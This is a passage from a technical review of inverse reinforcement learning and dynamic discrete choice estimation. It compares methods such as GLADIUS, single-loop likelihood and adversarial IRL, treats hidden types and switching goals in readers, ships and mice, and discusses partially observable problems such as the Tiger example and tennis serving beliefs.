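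The largest simulation had up to 100 extra variables with about 20 levels each, for some 10¹³⁰ states at most. GLADIUS's average error was 1.2 per cent with two extra variables, 2.5 per cent with five and 11.4 per cent with 100. Geng and colleagues' aggregation method had errors of 1.8 per cent with two and 2.8 per cent with five, and produced no result with 20 or more. The extra variables had no effect on costs or wear, so the simulation shows that GLADIUS can learn to ignore irrelevant variables, which is easier than learning a reward that depends on a hundred relevant ones.

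### Learning by acting in a simulator

An observer who knows the transition probabilities, or has a simulator, can generate as many next states as they need. In *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) use these samples to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices without fully solving the agent's problem for each guess at the reward.

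They show that, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the reward, the expected log likelihood equals the discounted reward the recorded agent collects minus V(s₀), the value of the starting state to an agent who behaves optimally. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best change in each weight is therefore proportional to the recorded agent's discounted total of that feature minus the total for the model's own behaviour. If the recorded buses average 2.0 discounted replacements and the simulated ones 2.6, the replacement cost is too low, so the algorithm raises it.

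In principle, the model should follow the best policy for the current reward, but finding that policy is slow. Zeng and colleagues instead improve the policy by a single step, simulate one history with it, adjust the reward slightly and repeat. The policy improves faster than the reward changes, so it stays close to the best one. This *single-loop* method replaces the two loops of the nested fixed-point algorithm.

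Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a neural-network reward, the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, though other rewards might fit better. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm approaches the best fit, which is unique if the reward for one action is known. The guarantee includes an extra term for errors in the Q-values used in each policy step. In practice, another algorithm trains a neural network to estimate those values, so the method still depends on how well that algorithm fits them. A constant in the bound also grows with the square root of the number of states and actions, so the bound is useless for a robot with continuous joint angles.

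Zeng and colleagues tested the method on such robots in five standard simulated tasks, with five expert demonstrations for each. The learned behaviour scored 86 to 99 per cent as high as the expert. On four of the tasks, it scored higher than every other method they compared. *Behavioural cloning*, which just trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state, scored 3 to 16 per cent as high as the expert.

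An imitator doesn't always need to infer a reward. In Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain's tests on simpler tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, behavioural cloning matched the expert after a single demonstration. They point out that imitation is the easier problem, because every solution to the reward-inference problem also predicts the expert's choices, but a method can predict those choices without finding the reward. High scores in the expert's own environment are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

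A better test is to use the inferred reward in a different setting. Zeng and colleagues inferred a reward from one demonstration by a simulated four-legged robot, then trained a robot with a disabled body to pursue it. The inferred reward partly carried over. The disabled robot scored 188 on the true reward, about 40 per cent less than the 320 scored by a robot trained on the true reward directly. IQ-Learn, a popular method that estimates Q without ensuring that it satisfies the Bellman equation, scored −1 on the same test.

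When there is no simulator and the transitions are unknown, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating a transition model from the records. The observer then subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is unreliable, which keeps the simulated agent away from situations that the records barely cover. However, errors in the model can then affect the reward.

### Training a reward against an imitator

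In adversarial IRL, the imitator that learns to fool the classifier also needs an environment to practise in. The classifier gives each move a score f and reports the probability that the expert made it as

exp f / [ exp f + π(a|s) ],

where π is the imitator's policy. When the imitator behaves exactly like the expert, the best the classifier can do is report one half for every move, which requires f to equal log π(a|s).

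To get a reward that carries over to new environments, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, who introduced the method in 2017, built the score from two functions of the state:

f = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to learn the reward, and h the value of each state. If the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the state, then log π(a|s) = r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form, with r in place of g and V in place of h.

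The formula fails when an action can lead to more than one next state. The expert's choice probability can't depend on which next state occurs, but the score does, through h(s′). Training can then only make the two match approximately, and g may not be the reward.

Even when outcomes are certain, changes in the reward function and h can offset each other. For example, if a lorry alternates between a depot and a customer, with β = 0.9, adding 10 to the reward at the customer and subtracting 9 at the depot gives the same scores if h at the customer also rises by 10. The observer therefore couldn't predict whether the lorry would wait at the customer if given the option. If the lorry could also have stayed at the depot, the ambiguity would shrink to a single constant, because both states could then follow the depot, which would fix the difference between their h values. In general, this requires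 that every pair of states be linked by a chain in which each state and the next can be reached from the same starting state.

In the test with the disabled robot, adversarial IRL's reward led to a score of 130, below the single-loop method's 188 but far above IQ-Learn's score. Zeng and colleagues left adversarial IRL out of their main comparison because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning. They were comparing it with their own method, but they cite two other papers that report similar results.

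### Route choice in Google Maps

The largest application is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* by Barnes and colleagues (2024). Its states are hundreds of millions of road segments, and the reward depends on which segments a traveller uses. Barnes and colleagues compressed the road network and fitted regions in parallel. To save more computation, they modelled the traveller's choices as random only for the next part of a trip and assumed that the traveller would then take the route with the highest total reward.

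Road networks avoid two difficulties that affect most other problems. Each turn leads to a known road, so the observer doesn't need a transition model and chance adds no variance to the next state's value. The traveller also has a destination, so the problem ends when they arrive.

Route quality, which improved by 16 to 24 per cent, is measured by how often the recommended route matches the one the traveller took. That is a good measure for a service meant to recommend routes people want. The improvement shows that IRL can predict choices on an enormous scale, but it is weaker evidence that the inferred reward is right. Suppose a bridge has no exit at its midpoint. A model that assigns costs of 2 and 8 to its two halves predicts the same routes as one that assigns 5 to each. If the city built an exit in the middle, the two models would make different predictions about who would use it.

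The number of matches also can't show why people prefer a road. With 360 million parameters, the model can adjust the rewards of individual segments separately. A segment might get a high reward because it is scenic or because it avoids a junction that isn't in the data, and how people would respond to a change in the junction depends on which explanation is right.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs to know about transitions | What restricts the reward | Main guarantee | Test of the inferred reward |
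|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear semi-gradient | Recorded steps only | Weighted sum of known features | Valid standard errors after correction | Simulated firms, five continuous variables |
| Approximate value iteration | Recorded steps only | Weighted sum of known features | Valid standard errors after correction, if each regression is accurate enough | The same firms |
| GLADIUS | Recorded steps only | Anchor action | Finds the best fit, if the network is large enough | Simulated buses, mileage and 100 irrelevant variables |
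| Single-loop likelihood | Transition probabilities or a simulator | Anchor action, if the reward is to be unique | Finds the best fit for a weighted sum of features | Disabled robot, 59% of the achievable score |
| Adversarial IRL | A simulator | Depends only on the state | Correct up to a constant, if outcomes are certain and the states are connected | Disabled robot, 41% of the achievable score |

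Avoiding a transition model saves the most work when the records have many variables that are hard to predict. It can also make the estimates more reliable, because a wrong model of how fuel prices change can't distort the estimated cost of an engine. But Adusumilli and Eckardt note that the nested fixed-point algorithm gives more precise estimates when the observer knows the transition probabilities.

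The observer may still need a transition model to make predictions. If the company subsidises replacements, only the reward changes. The observer can recalculate the reward for each recorded step and train a new policy on these steps, as Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain suggest. The result is reliable only if the new policy stays close to situations in the records. If the routes get longer, the transitions change, and the observer has to model them.

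### Confidence intervals for machine-learned rewards

A random forest or neural network smooths its estimates, which reduces noise but adds bias. With enough records, the bias can be larger than the sampling error, so an ordinary confidence interval around the estimate may miss the true value far more often than its stated confidence level implies.

Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias with a correction similar to Adusumilli and Eckardt's. The simplest case is a manager who ignores the future. Suppose the records contain thousands of rare states, and in each one he has a 20 per cent chance of replacing the engine, but a neural network estimates 25 per cent. The observer wants the average of log π(replace), which is the value of always replacing the engine under the log-policy reward. The network gives log 0.25, or −1.39, but the true figure is log 0.2, or −1.61.

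The mistake becomes visible when the observer pools the states, because no single state appears often enough to reveal it. The observer divides the actual replacement rate by the rate the network predicted, which gives 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. This ratio is 0.20 below 1, so the observer subtracts 0.20 from the estimate and gets −1.59. The correction uses only an average, yet it removes nine-tenths of the error. The observer should apply it to records that the network didn't train on, because a network can fit chance patterns in its training data.

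For a manager who looks ahead, the value of a policy depends on both his choice probabilities and the transitions, so each needs a correction. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the correction for transitions can come from existing methods for data with recorded rewards. If the observer fixes the reward with an anchor or another normalisation, the calculation must also include the normalisation's effect on the estimate.

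After these corrections, the remaining bias depends on products and squares of the errors in the machine-learned parts. With 10,000 agents, sampling error is on the order of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. An error of 0.05 in one machine-learned part is five times that size, but the product of two such errors is 0.0025, a quarter of the sampling error. In general, the errors must shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size, which is a much weaker requirement than the usual one over the square root.

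Adusumilli and Eckardt's standard errors are for the weights in a reward formula, and they are valid only if the formula is right. Van der Laan and colleagues allow the reward to have any form and construct intervals for summaries of it. One summary is the value of a policy when the agent adapts to losing some options, as in the earlier example of a ban on replacing low-mileage engines.

The intervals require the agent to take every action with at least some minimum probability in every state. In the example above, each replacement counts for 1/0.25, or four. If the network estimated a probability of 0.001, one replacement would count for a thousand and could determine the result. Zurcher never replaced an engine with less than 121,300 miles on it in Rust's main sample, so an interval for a policy of replacing newer engines would depend almost entirely on assumptions.

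The intervals also do not account for mistakes in the model of behaviour. If the anchor is wrong, or the manager acted on something the records leave out, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

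## Can a hidden variable and a large state space be handled together?

The neural-network methods assume that the records include everything the agent acts on except the choice shocks. The EM algorithm allows for hidden types and hidden states, but the examples so far had only a few recorded states. Many real problems have both hidden variables and a large state space. For example, a reader deciding whether to pay for the next chapter of a serial responds to the text, which rarely repeats, and to their own dislike of paying, which nobody recorded.

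### Why the combination is harder

Suppose an observer runs the EM algorithm with weighted counts on a state space so large that no state appears twice. In one of these states, the manager keeps the engine of a bus that has a 36 per cent chance of being sound. The count for sound buses in that state is 0.36 keeps out of 0.36 decisions, and the count for lemons is 0.64 out of 0.64, so the estimated probability of keeping the engine is one for both types. In every other state, the observed decision also gets a probability of one under both types, and so does each bus's whole history. In the next round, the algorithm therefore assigns every bus the fleet-wide probability of being a lemon, which erases any earlier distinction between individual buses.

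The observer therefore needs a function, such as a neural network, that uses behaviour in one state to estimate behaviour in similar ones. But EM re-estimates this function in every round, separately for each type. If training one network took ten minutes, the 27 rounds that Bonhomme and colleagues needed for two types would take nine hours, and the 294 rounds they needed for eight types would take 16 days. Starting each round from the previous round's networks and training them only briefly would save time.

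Small errors in the networks also add up over a long history. Suppose a reader is equally likely to belong to either of two types, but errors in the networks make each of her choices seem 5 per cent more probable under the first type than under the second. After 40 choices, the observer would be 88 per cent sure that she belongs to the first type, and after 200, practically certain.

A flexible network can also attribute the effect of a hidden type to the recorded state. In the fleet where half the buses are lemons, the manager's second-year replacement rate is 34 per cent for buses whose engines he replaced in the first year and 22 per cent for the rest. A network that has last year's decision as an input will learn these rates, which predict his choices better than a single rate of 25 per cent. But they suggest that one replacement makes him more likely to choose another. If the company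 itself replaced every engine in the first year, the network would predict a 34 per cent replacement rate in the second, but the manager would replace only 25 per cent.

Leaving out last year's decision may not solve this. With enough variables, some combination of purchase date, route and fuel use may be unique to one bus, and the network can then learn that bus's replacement rate.

### An EM loop around a neural network

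Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang address both difficulties in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (2026), a study of a platform that publishes fiction in instalments. In *Selected Abstracts*, Lee says they used 15 months of detailed reading and payment records. Rawat and Rust explain that the state includes the chapters' text, and that the study estimates the reward with neural networks through adversarial IRL, which trains an imitator to fool a classifier.

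To allow for differences between readers, Lee and colleagues put an EM loop around this method. The documentation for an open-source version, econirl's *AIRL-Het*, describes the steps. Each segment of readers has its own reward, classifier and imitator. As in Arcidiacono and Miller's algorithm, each reader's choices count towards a segment in proportion to the probability that she belongs to it, and every round updates these probabilities. If a reader has read several books, the method pulls her segment probabilities for those books towards each other, since a segment is meant to describe a person.

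The original method's state-only reward doesn't suit readers, because paying for a chapter costs money and waiting for free access doesn't. Lee and colleagues instead use leaving the series as an anchor action. They assume that leaving has a reward of zero and that nothing of value follows it. The classifier's score has the same form as before, except that the reward, g, can now depend on the action:

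f = g(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where h is again the value of the state. For leaving, the first two terms are zero, so the score is −h(s). When the imitator matches the readers, the score also equals log π(a|s). Therefore h(s) = −log π(leave|s), which is Hotz and Miller's formula with leaving as the reference action. The reward for reading is then

g(s,read) = log π(read|s) + h(s) − βh(s′).

Suppose 60 per cent of a segment's readers pay for the next chapter, 5 per cent leave and the rest wait. At the following chapter, 10 per cent leave. With β = 0.9, the value of the present state is −log 0.05, or 3.00, and the value of the next state is −log 0.10, or 2.30. The reward for reading is log 0.60 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 2.30 = 0.41.

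This assumes that leaving is equally good at every point in the story. Suppose the current chapter ends on a cliffhanger, which makes leaving one unit worse than usual. The true reward for reading on is then −0.59. The observer would infer that the next chapter gives readers pleasure, when they read on only to avoid not knowing what happens. The anchor also sets the value of leaving to zero in every reader segment, so the observer can't tell whether a segment enjoys the story more or has less to do elsewhere.

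Lee and colleagues found two main segments of readers, Pay & Read and Wait & Read, which together account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In their counterfactuals, free access helps readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker chapters, which can increase their later purchases. The platform would therefore earn more by charging for the most engaging chapters and leaving the weaker ones free.

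Rawat and Rust say that this model, estimated on the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group changed its behaviour. They give no figures, and Lee's own summary of the paper mentions counterfactual analyses but no experiment. If confirmed, the prediction would be much stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to held-out choices.

A companion paper by Lee, Vineet Kumar and Sudhir reports the kind of effects the model would have to predict. It studies an American fiction platform that shortened the wait for free chapters by different amounts, across 10,000 series and more than a million users. The paper estimates the effects by comparing matched groups before and after the change, instead of modelling rewards. Shorter waits increased reading substantially. Moderate cuts to the wait could raise revenue, while drastic cuts could reduce paid reading,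 though less so in series with strong cliffhangers.

### Sorting people without recovering their rewards

The econirl package has two simulations with known true rewards. They don't reproduce Lee and colleagues' results, which require proprietary data, according to econirl's *Serialized-Content Example*.

The first simulates readers in two segments, with 61 states and a choice of reading, waiting or leaving. The algorithm put 89.5 per cent of reading histories in the right segment, and its estimated policies were close to the true ones. The largest *total variation* between an estimated policy and the true one was 0.06, where 0 means the two are identical and 1 means they never choose the same action. The estimated rewards were less reliable for counterfactuals that changed the transition probabilities than for those that changed the reward. Using them to choose a policy lost at most 0.015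 in value when the reward changed by a known amount, but up to 0.119 when the transition probabilities changed.

In the second simulation, econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types*, 250 viewers each choose 40 times between watching one of three categories of video and leaving. Half are "binge" viewers, who keep watching the same category, and half are "samplers", who soon tire of a category and switch or leave. The table shows the total variation between the estimated and true policies.

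| Method | Distance from binge viewers | Distance from samplers | Viewers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL with two types | 0.33 | 0.64 | 99.6% |
| Adversarial IRL with one type | 0.36 | 0.96 | |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL with one type | 0.09 | 0.89 | |

A distance of 0.64 is very large, although the documentation says the two-type method "recovers both types". The policy follows from the estimated reward, so the samplers' reward must be wrong too. The algorithm can still sort nearly everyone correctly because it only compares how probable each viewer's choices are under the two estimated policies, and two poor estimates can be good enough for that. It sorted fewer people correctly in the first simulation, where its policies were much better. We therefore can't tell from correct grouping whether the estimated rewards are correct.

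Both simulations have only a few states, and the software needs transition probabilities that are supplied or estimated beforehand. The simulations test how hidden types are handled, but not whether the method still works when the state is a chapter of text. The software also gives no standard errors, because adversarial training doesn't maximise a likelihood. For the same reason, EM's usual guarantee that no round lowers the likelihood doesn't apply.

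### Grouping people first

The observer can avoid the loop by first sorting people into groups with k-means and then training a network for each group. The second step can use GLADIUS or any other method for large state spaces without modifying the method, and each network needs training only once.

But the averages may reflect circumstances instead of preferences, as with the buses on hard and easy routes. Suppose all readers are alike, and each pays for 60 per cent of the chapters that follow a cliffhanger and 20 per cent of the others. Someone reading a thriller in which half the chapters end on a cliffhanger will pay for 40 per cent of them. Someone reading a quieter series, where only a tenth do, will pay for 24 per cent. Grouping readers by the share of chapters they pay for would put these two in different groups.

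The observer can compare people in the same state when there are few states, but if the states are chapters of text, two readers of different books may never share one. The observer could instead train one network on everybody and group readers by how far their choices depart from its predictions. But if the network has already learned to identify individuals from their states, those departures will be too small to be much use for grouping.

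Splitting the data also leaves less of it to train each network. For example, if the anchor decisions were Rust's 60 engine replacements, GLADIUS would have only about 30 in each of two equal groups.

econirl combines grouping with EM. As an option, it sorts reading histories by how often the reader took each action and uses these groups as a starting guess. This usually reduces the number of EM rounds, and later rounds can correct mistakes in the sorting.

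### A learned code for each demonstrator

A third design replaces the groups with a *latent code*, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from a few of a person's demonstrations. Everyone shares the same reward and policy, which take the code as an extra input. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. InfoGAIL uses discrete codes to distinguish styles of behaviour and learns only a policy, while PEMIRL uses a continuous code and also learns a reward.

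The code can vary continuously between demonstrators, and the observer can calculate a new person's code without retraining. The method assumes that each person's preferences stay the same across demonstrations and that a few demonstrations are enough to reveal them.

It also assumes that the code will represent preferences, although nothing in the training ensures this. PEMIRL includes a training term favoring codes that carry information about the demonstrations, because a network could otherwise ignore the code. But that information may be something other than preferences, such as a ship's usual destination. The observer may then conclude that two captains have different tastes when they only have different customers. This is the opposite of the error in the lemons example, where the network attributed the effect of a hidden type to the recorded state.

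Researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificial tasks with built-in differences between demonstrators. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues applied PEMIRL to 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. They divided the sea into 14,206 cells about seven kilometres wide, and at each step a ship could stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. The state also included ice, wind and waves, the destination's position, and nine characteristics of the ship. They tested the method on 41 ships absent from the training data, setting aside three voyages by each ship to calculate its code.

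The study compared three models. The first had a single reward, a weighted sum of the recorded features. The second replaced this with a neural network, and the third added a code of eight numbers for each ship. The neural network improved the held-out likelihood by 50.9 per cent over the weighted sum, and adding the code reduced it by 16.5 per cent. The model with the code still predicted better than the weighted sum, so comparing only those two would have made the neural network's improvement appear to come from the code.

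One possible explanation is that three voyages are too few to calculate a useful code. But Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also examined what the codes contained and ran a pre-registered test in which they hid some of the features. They concluded that routes and recorded conditions explained most of the differences between ships. Before adding a code, an observer can test whether demonstrators still differ after allowing for everything in the records.

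The rankings changed on tests that went beyond predicting the next move. The weighted sum produced the most realistic routes, which averaged 77 per cent of the correct length. Both neural networks produced routes that were 12 to 14 times too long. But when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained an agent from scratch on each reward, the weighted sum did worst. Agents trained on the neural-network rewards reached their destination about 59 per cent of the time, with or without the code. Nobody knows the captains' true rewards, so these tests can't show which model came closest to them.

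The best predictor of the next move was an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next and has no reward function. Earlier moves in the same voyage were more informative than a code calculated from the ship's other voyages. We would expect this if the important hidden influences change during a voyage, although the memory may just record which way the ship is heading.

### Rewards that switch over time

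Neuroscientists have a similar problem with animals, whose goals can change within a single recording. Several groups have tested their methods on data from ten thirsty mice that explored a labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. The labyrinth has 127 points, one of which supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk therefore has a reason to go elsewhere, but its position alone doesn't show whether it has just drunk.

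*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes three earlier methods. Dynamic IRL (2022) lets the reward change smoothly but has to solve a separate decision problem for each time step. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (2024) lets the mouse switch between a few reward functions, but the chance of a switch depends only on the current one, so the method can't represent thirst that builds up. SWIRL (2025) also lets the mouse's position affect the switches, and adds recent history to the state. Remembering two positions turns 127 states into 16,129, and remembering three would make over two million.

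Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM, avoids this growth by summarising the history in a small recurrent network with a memory like the LSTM's. At each step, the network gives a probability for each goal, and the observer adjusts these probabilities according to how well each goal explains the mouse's move. Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that the mouse wants water and a 30 per cent chance that it is going home. If the mouse then makes a turn with probability 0.2 under the first goal and 0.8 under the second, the chance that it wants water falls to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37 per cent. An EM loop alternates between calculating these probabilities and re-estimating the network and the reward for each goal.

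They divided the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps. With three goals, PRISM had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. These values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 52 per cent and 48 per cent for the mice's actual moves. The three goals looked like seeking water, going home and exploring, as in earlier studies.

Some of PRISM's lead may come from the network's input, which at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step. If one goal meant always turning left and another always turning right, a network given the turn could choose the matching goal and perfectly "predict" a mouse that turned at random. This could inflate PRISM's held-out score if Sheng and colleagues used the same goal probabilities to calculate it. They also penalised rapid changes of goal in the mouse experiment, so the long stretches with a single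 goal are partly a product of the method.

A simulation with known rewards provides better evidence that PRISM can recover them. An agent in a 5 × 5 grid tries to reach one corner, but each time it meets a barrier, it becomes more likely to give up and head for the opposite corner. The observer doesn't see how many barriers the agent has met. With 1,024 simulated histories, PRISM predicted best and came closest to the true values under both goals. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted nearly as well but was less accurate about the value of giving up, so two methods that predict held-out data about equally well can differ in how well they recover rewards.

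PRISM still needs a list of states and their transition probabilities, so it can handle a long history but not a large state space. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends its model of behaviour to freely moving mice. But it estimates rewards only in the discrete experiments, because recovering the reward requires the value of every possible next state, which the method can calculate only when the states are discrete.

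People also switch goals. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Schubert and Engel (2026) studied repeated games in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. They classed 21.4 per cent of players as "Switchers", who often change their intentions. A model with permanent types would have to represent such a player as a steady mixture of cooperator and free-rider, and would not capture that lapses in cooperation are often brief.

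### Tests with a known reward

In the studies described here, the tests with a known reward have few states, and those with many states can check only behaviour.

| Test | Recorded states | Hidden variable | What the estimates can be checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| econirl, serial fiction | 61 | Two types | True rewards and policies |
| econirl, video viewers | 65 | Two types | True policies |
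| Sheng and colleagues, grid | 25 | Changing goal | True values |
| Sheng and colleagues, mice | 127 | Changing goal | Held-out moves |
| Vaidheeswaran and colleagues, ships | 14,206 cells, plus conditions | Code for each ship | Held-out moves, whole routes, newly trained agents |
| Lee and colleagues, serial fiction | Chapter text | Segments of readers | A field experiment, according to Rawat and Rust |

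A simulation could test a hidden variable and a large state space together. GLADIUS's largest test already has buses with 100 extra variables. A researcher could make half of those buses lemons, let some of the extra variables affect running costs, and check whether a method finds the right costs for each type.

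## What if the demonstrator is uncertain too, or part of the record is missing?

Suppose a bus engine has a cracked block that the records don't mention. Perhaps a mechanic told the manager, who then acts on something the observer can't see, as he did with the lemons. Perhaps nobody knows about the crack, and the manager has only the oil pressure to go on. Or perhaps the mechanic wrote it down, but the page for that month is lost.

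An observer who mistakes one of these situations for another can infer the wrong reward. If the manager doesn't know whether the block is cracked, he may pay for an inspection before deciding what to do. An observer who assumes the manager already knows can explain the payment only by concluding that he likes inspections.

### Acting on a belief

An agent that can't see the state faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor of an ordinary decision process. It also has signals, a probability O(z|s′,a) of receiving signal z when action a has led to state s′, and a starting belief about the state.

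In principle the agent's best action depends on every signal it has ever received. But its current belief b(s), the probability it gives to each state, contains everything in that history that helps to predict the future. After each action and signal, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) is proportional to O(z|s′,a) Σₛ p(s′|s,a) b(s).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses a standard example called the Tiger problem. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, while opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time.

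The agent starts with a belief of 50 per cent that the tiger is on the left. If it hears the tiger there, the belief rises to 85 per cent. Opening the right-hand door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the belief rises to 97 per cent and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the belief returns to 50 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the other side.

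The agent's problem is now an ordinary decision process with the belief as its state. An agent that follows the best policy here only ever holds five different beliefs.

### Finding the reward behind the policy

Apart from the reward, Choi and Kim's observer has to know everything about the agent's problem, including how reliable the signals are and what the agent believed at the start. Their method assumes that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and always takes the best action, so there are no choice shocks. The observer also needs either the agent's complete policy or a record of its actions and signals from which to reconstruct its beliefs.

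A complete policy may be available when people wrote it by hand, as engineers sometimes do for telephone dialogue systems. Choi and Kim represent such a policy as a small machine in which each node specifies an action and, for every signal that might follow, the next node. The policy for the Tiger problem has five nodes.

If the agent's policy is the best one, no departure from it can do better. There are infinitely many departures, so Choi and Kim check only those that last a single step, and only at beliefs the agent reaches. For any policy, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, so Choi and Kim look for the reward that makes the agent's policy better than the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty for every nonzero reward.

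Even one-step departures can be too many to compare, because the agent could change its response to every signal at once. The Tiger problem has 375 such departures, and a maze called Heaven/Hell, with 20 states and 11 signals, has about 4.6 × 10¹⁵. Choi and Kim use a theorem about POMDPs to show that it is enough to change the response to one signal at a time, apart from actions the policy never uses. This leaves 39 comparisons for the Tiger problem and 3,260 for the maze, which took about six seconds.

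They tested the method on five problems by training a new agent on each inferred reward and scoring it on the true one. In four problems, the new agent did as well as the original agent. In the fifth, where a rover decides which rocks to sample, the new agent scored 13.4 points lower than an expert who scored about 21. Both the expert's policy and a much worse one were optimal for the inferred reward.

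The maze shows how a reward can pass this test and still misrepresent what the agent wants. One of two places is heaven and the other is hell, and the agent has to find out from a priest which is which. The true reward is 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell. The inferred reward gives 1 for moving in particular directions along the agent's route, which goes to the priest and then to heaven. The agent visited the priest only for information, but the inferred reward could make the visit attractive even to an agent that already knew where heaven was.

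When the observer has only records of behaviour, Choi and Kim assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The algorithm guesses the weights, solves the agent's POMDP to get a policy, compares that policy with the expert's records and adjusts the weights. One version compares the two policies' total rewards, and another compares their discounted totals of each feature. The table shows how agents trained on the inferred rewards scored on the true reward. The experiments used 2,000 recorded histories and a separate feature for every state and action.

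| Problem | States | Expert | Comparing total rewards | Comparing feature totals | Seconds, comparing feature totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 7 |
| One-dimensional maze | 4 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 5 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 8.47 | 8.64 | 728 |
| Rock sampling | 129 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 13,486 |

Comparing feature totals worked better because very different weights can produce nearly the same total reward. With only the 11 features needed to describe the rock problem's true reward, both versions scored at least 20. Solving POMDPs for trial rewards took an average of 79 per cent of the computing time across these experiments. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm has the same bottleneck, but the problems it solves are easier.

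### A preference or a mistaken belief?

Choi and Kim can reconstruct the agent's beliefs because they assume that the agent understands its situation correctly. Without that assumption, the observer may not be able to separate what the agent wants from what it believes.

Suppose a woman chooses between two doors, each with a prize behind it, and opens the left one 73 per cent of the time. By the softmax rule, the left door is worth one unit more to her than the right. She may know that both prizes are there, and value the left one at 2 and the right one at 1. Or she may value both at 2 but wrongly believe that there is only a 50 per cent chance of a prize on the right. Or she may value the left prize at 2 and the right one at 4, but believe that there is only a 25 per cent chance that the right one is there.

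More records of the same choice can't show which explanation is right, because the choice depends only on the value of each prize multiplied by her probability of getting it. The explanations differ in what she would do if somebody showed her that both prizes were there. She would still open the left door 73 per cent of the time if she preferred the left prize, but 50 per cent if she valued them equally and 12 per cent if she preferred the right prize.

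The same problem affects every estimate of the bus manager's costs. Those estimates relied on what economists call *rational expectations*, the assumption that he expected engines to wear at the rate in the records. In the miniature garage, the running cost of 1.39 for high-mileage engines assumes that he put the chance of reaching high mileage at 25 per cent. If he wrongly believed that the chance was 40 per cent, the same choices would imply a cost of 1.70, as on the long route. Telling him the true rate would then raise his replacements of high-mileage engines from 50 to 58 per cent, because a new engine would last longer than he had thought. If he already knew the true rate, telling him would not change how often he replaced them.

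Some researchers allow for mistaken beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that the agent acts optimally for the POMDP it thinks it faces, which may differ from the real one. The observer then has to estimate the agent's model of the world as well as its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* instead assumes that the expert knows the true model, and uses the expert's choices to learn about the environment. The same choice can therefore be evidence of a mistaken belief or evidence about the environment, depending on how much the observer trusts the expert.

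### Tennis serves, where the reward is known

Beliefs are easier to infer when the observer knows what the agent wants. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assume that a professional tennis player wants to win his current service game, and ask what he must believe about his serves.

The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. His best choice depends on how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the point if it does. These probabilities can vary with the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of his last two first serves, since repeating a stroke may make it easier.

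Anderson and colleagues estimated these probabilities in two ways, mainly for ten pairings of top men on hard courts. They first used only the results of the serves. They then fitted a model to both the results and the choices of direction, requiring the choices to be the best ones given the probabilities, apart from small choice shocks. They interpret the second set as the server's beliefs. If his beliefs were accurate and he chose well, the two sets would match.

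The estimated choice shocks were tiny, so a server who uses all three directions must believe that they give him nearly the same chance of winning, but the results suggested that some directions were better than others. Using probabilities estimated from the results, Anderson and colleagues calculated that changing only where he served could raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to about 92 per cent, and Federer's from 82 to 88 per cent.

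These gains are large partly because of how tennis is scored. If a server who wins half the points starts to win 55 per cent of them, his chance of winning the game rises from 50 to 62 per cent. Anderson and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies, which looked at single points, missed the mistakes. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fitted the theory of optimal play very closely.

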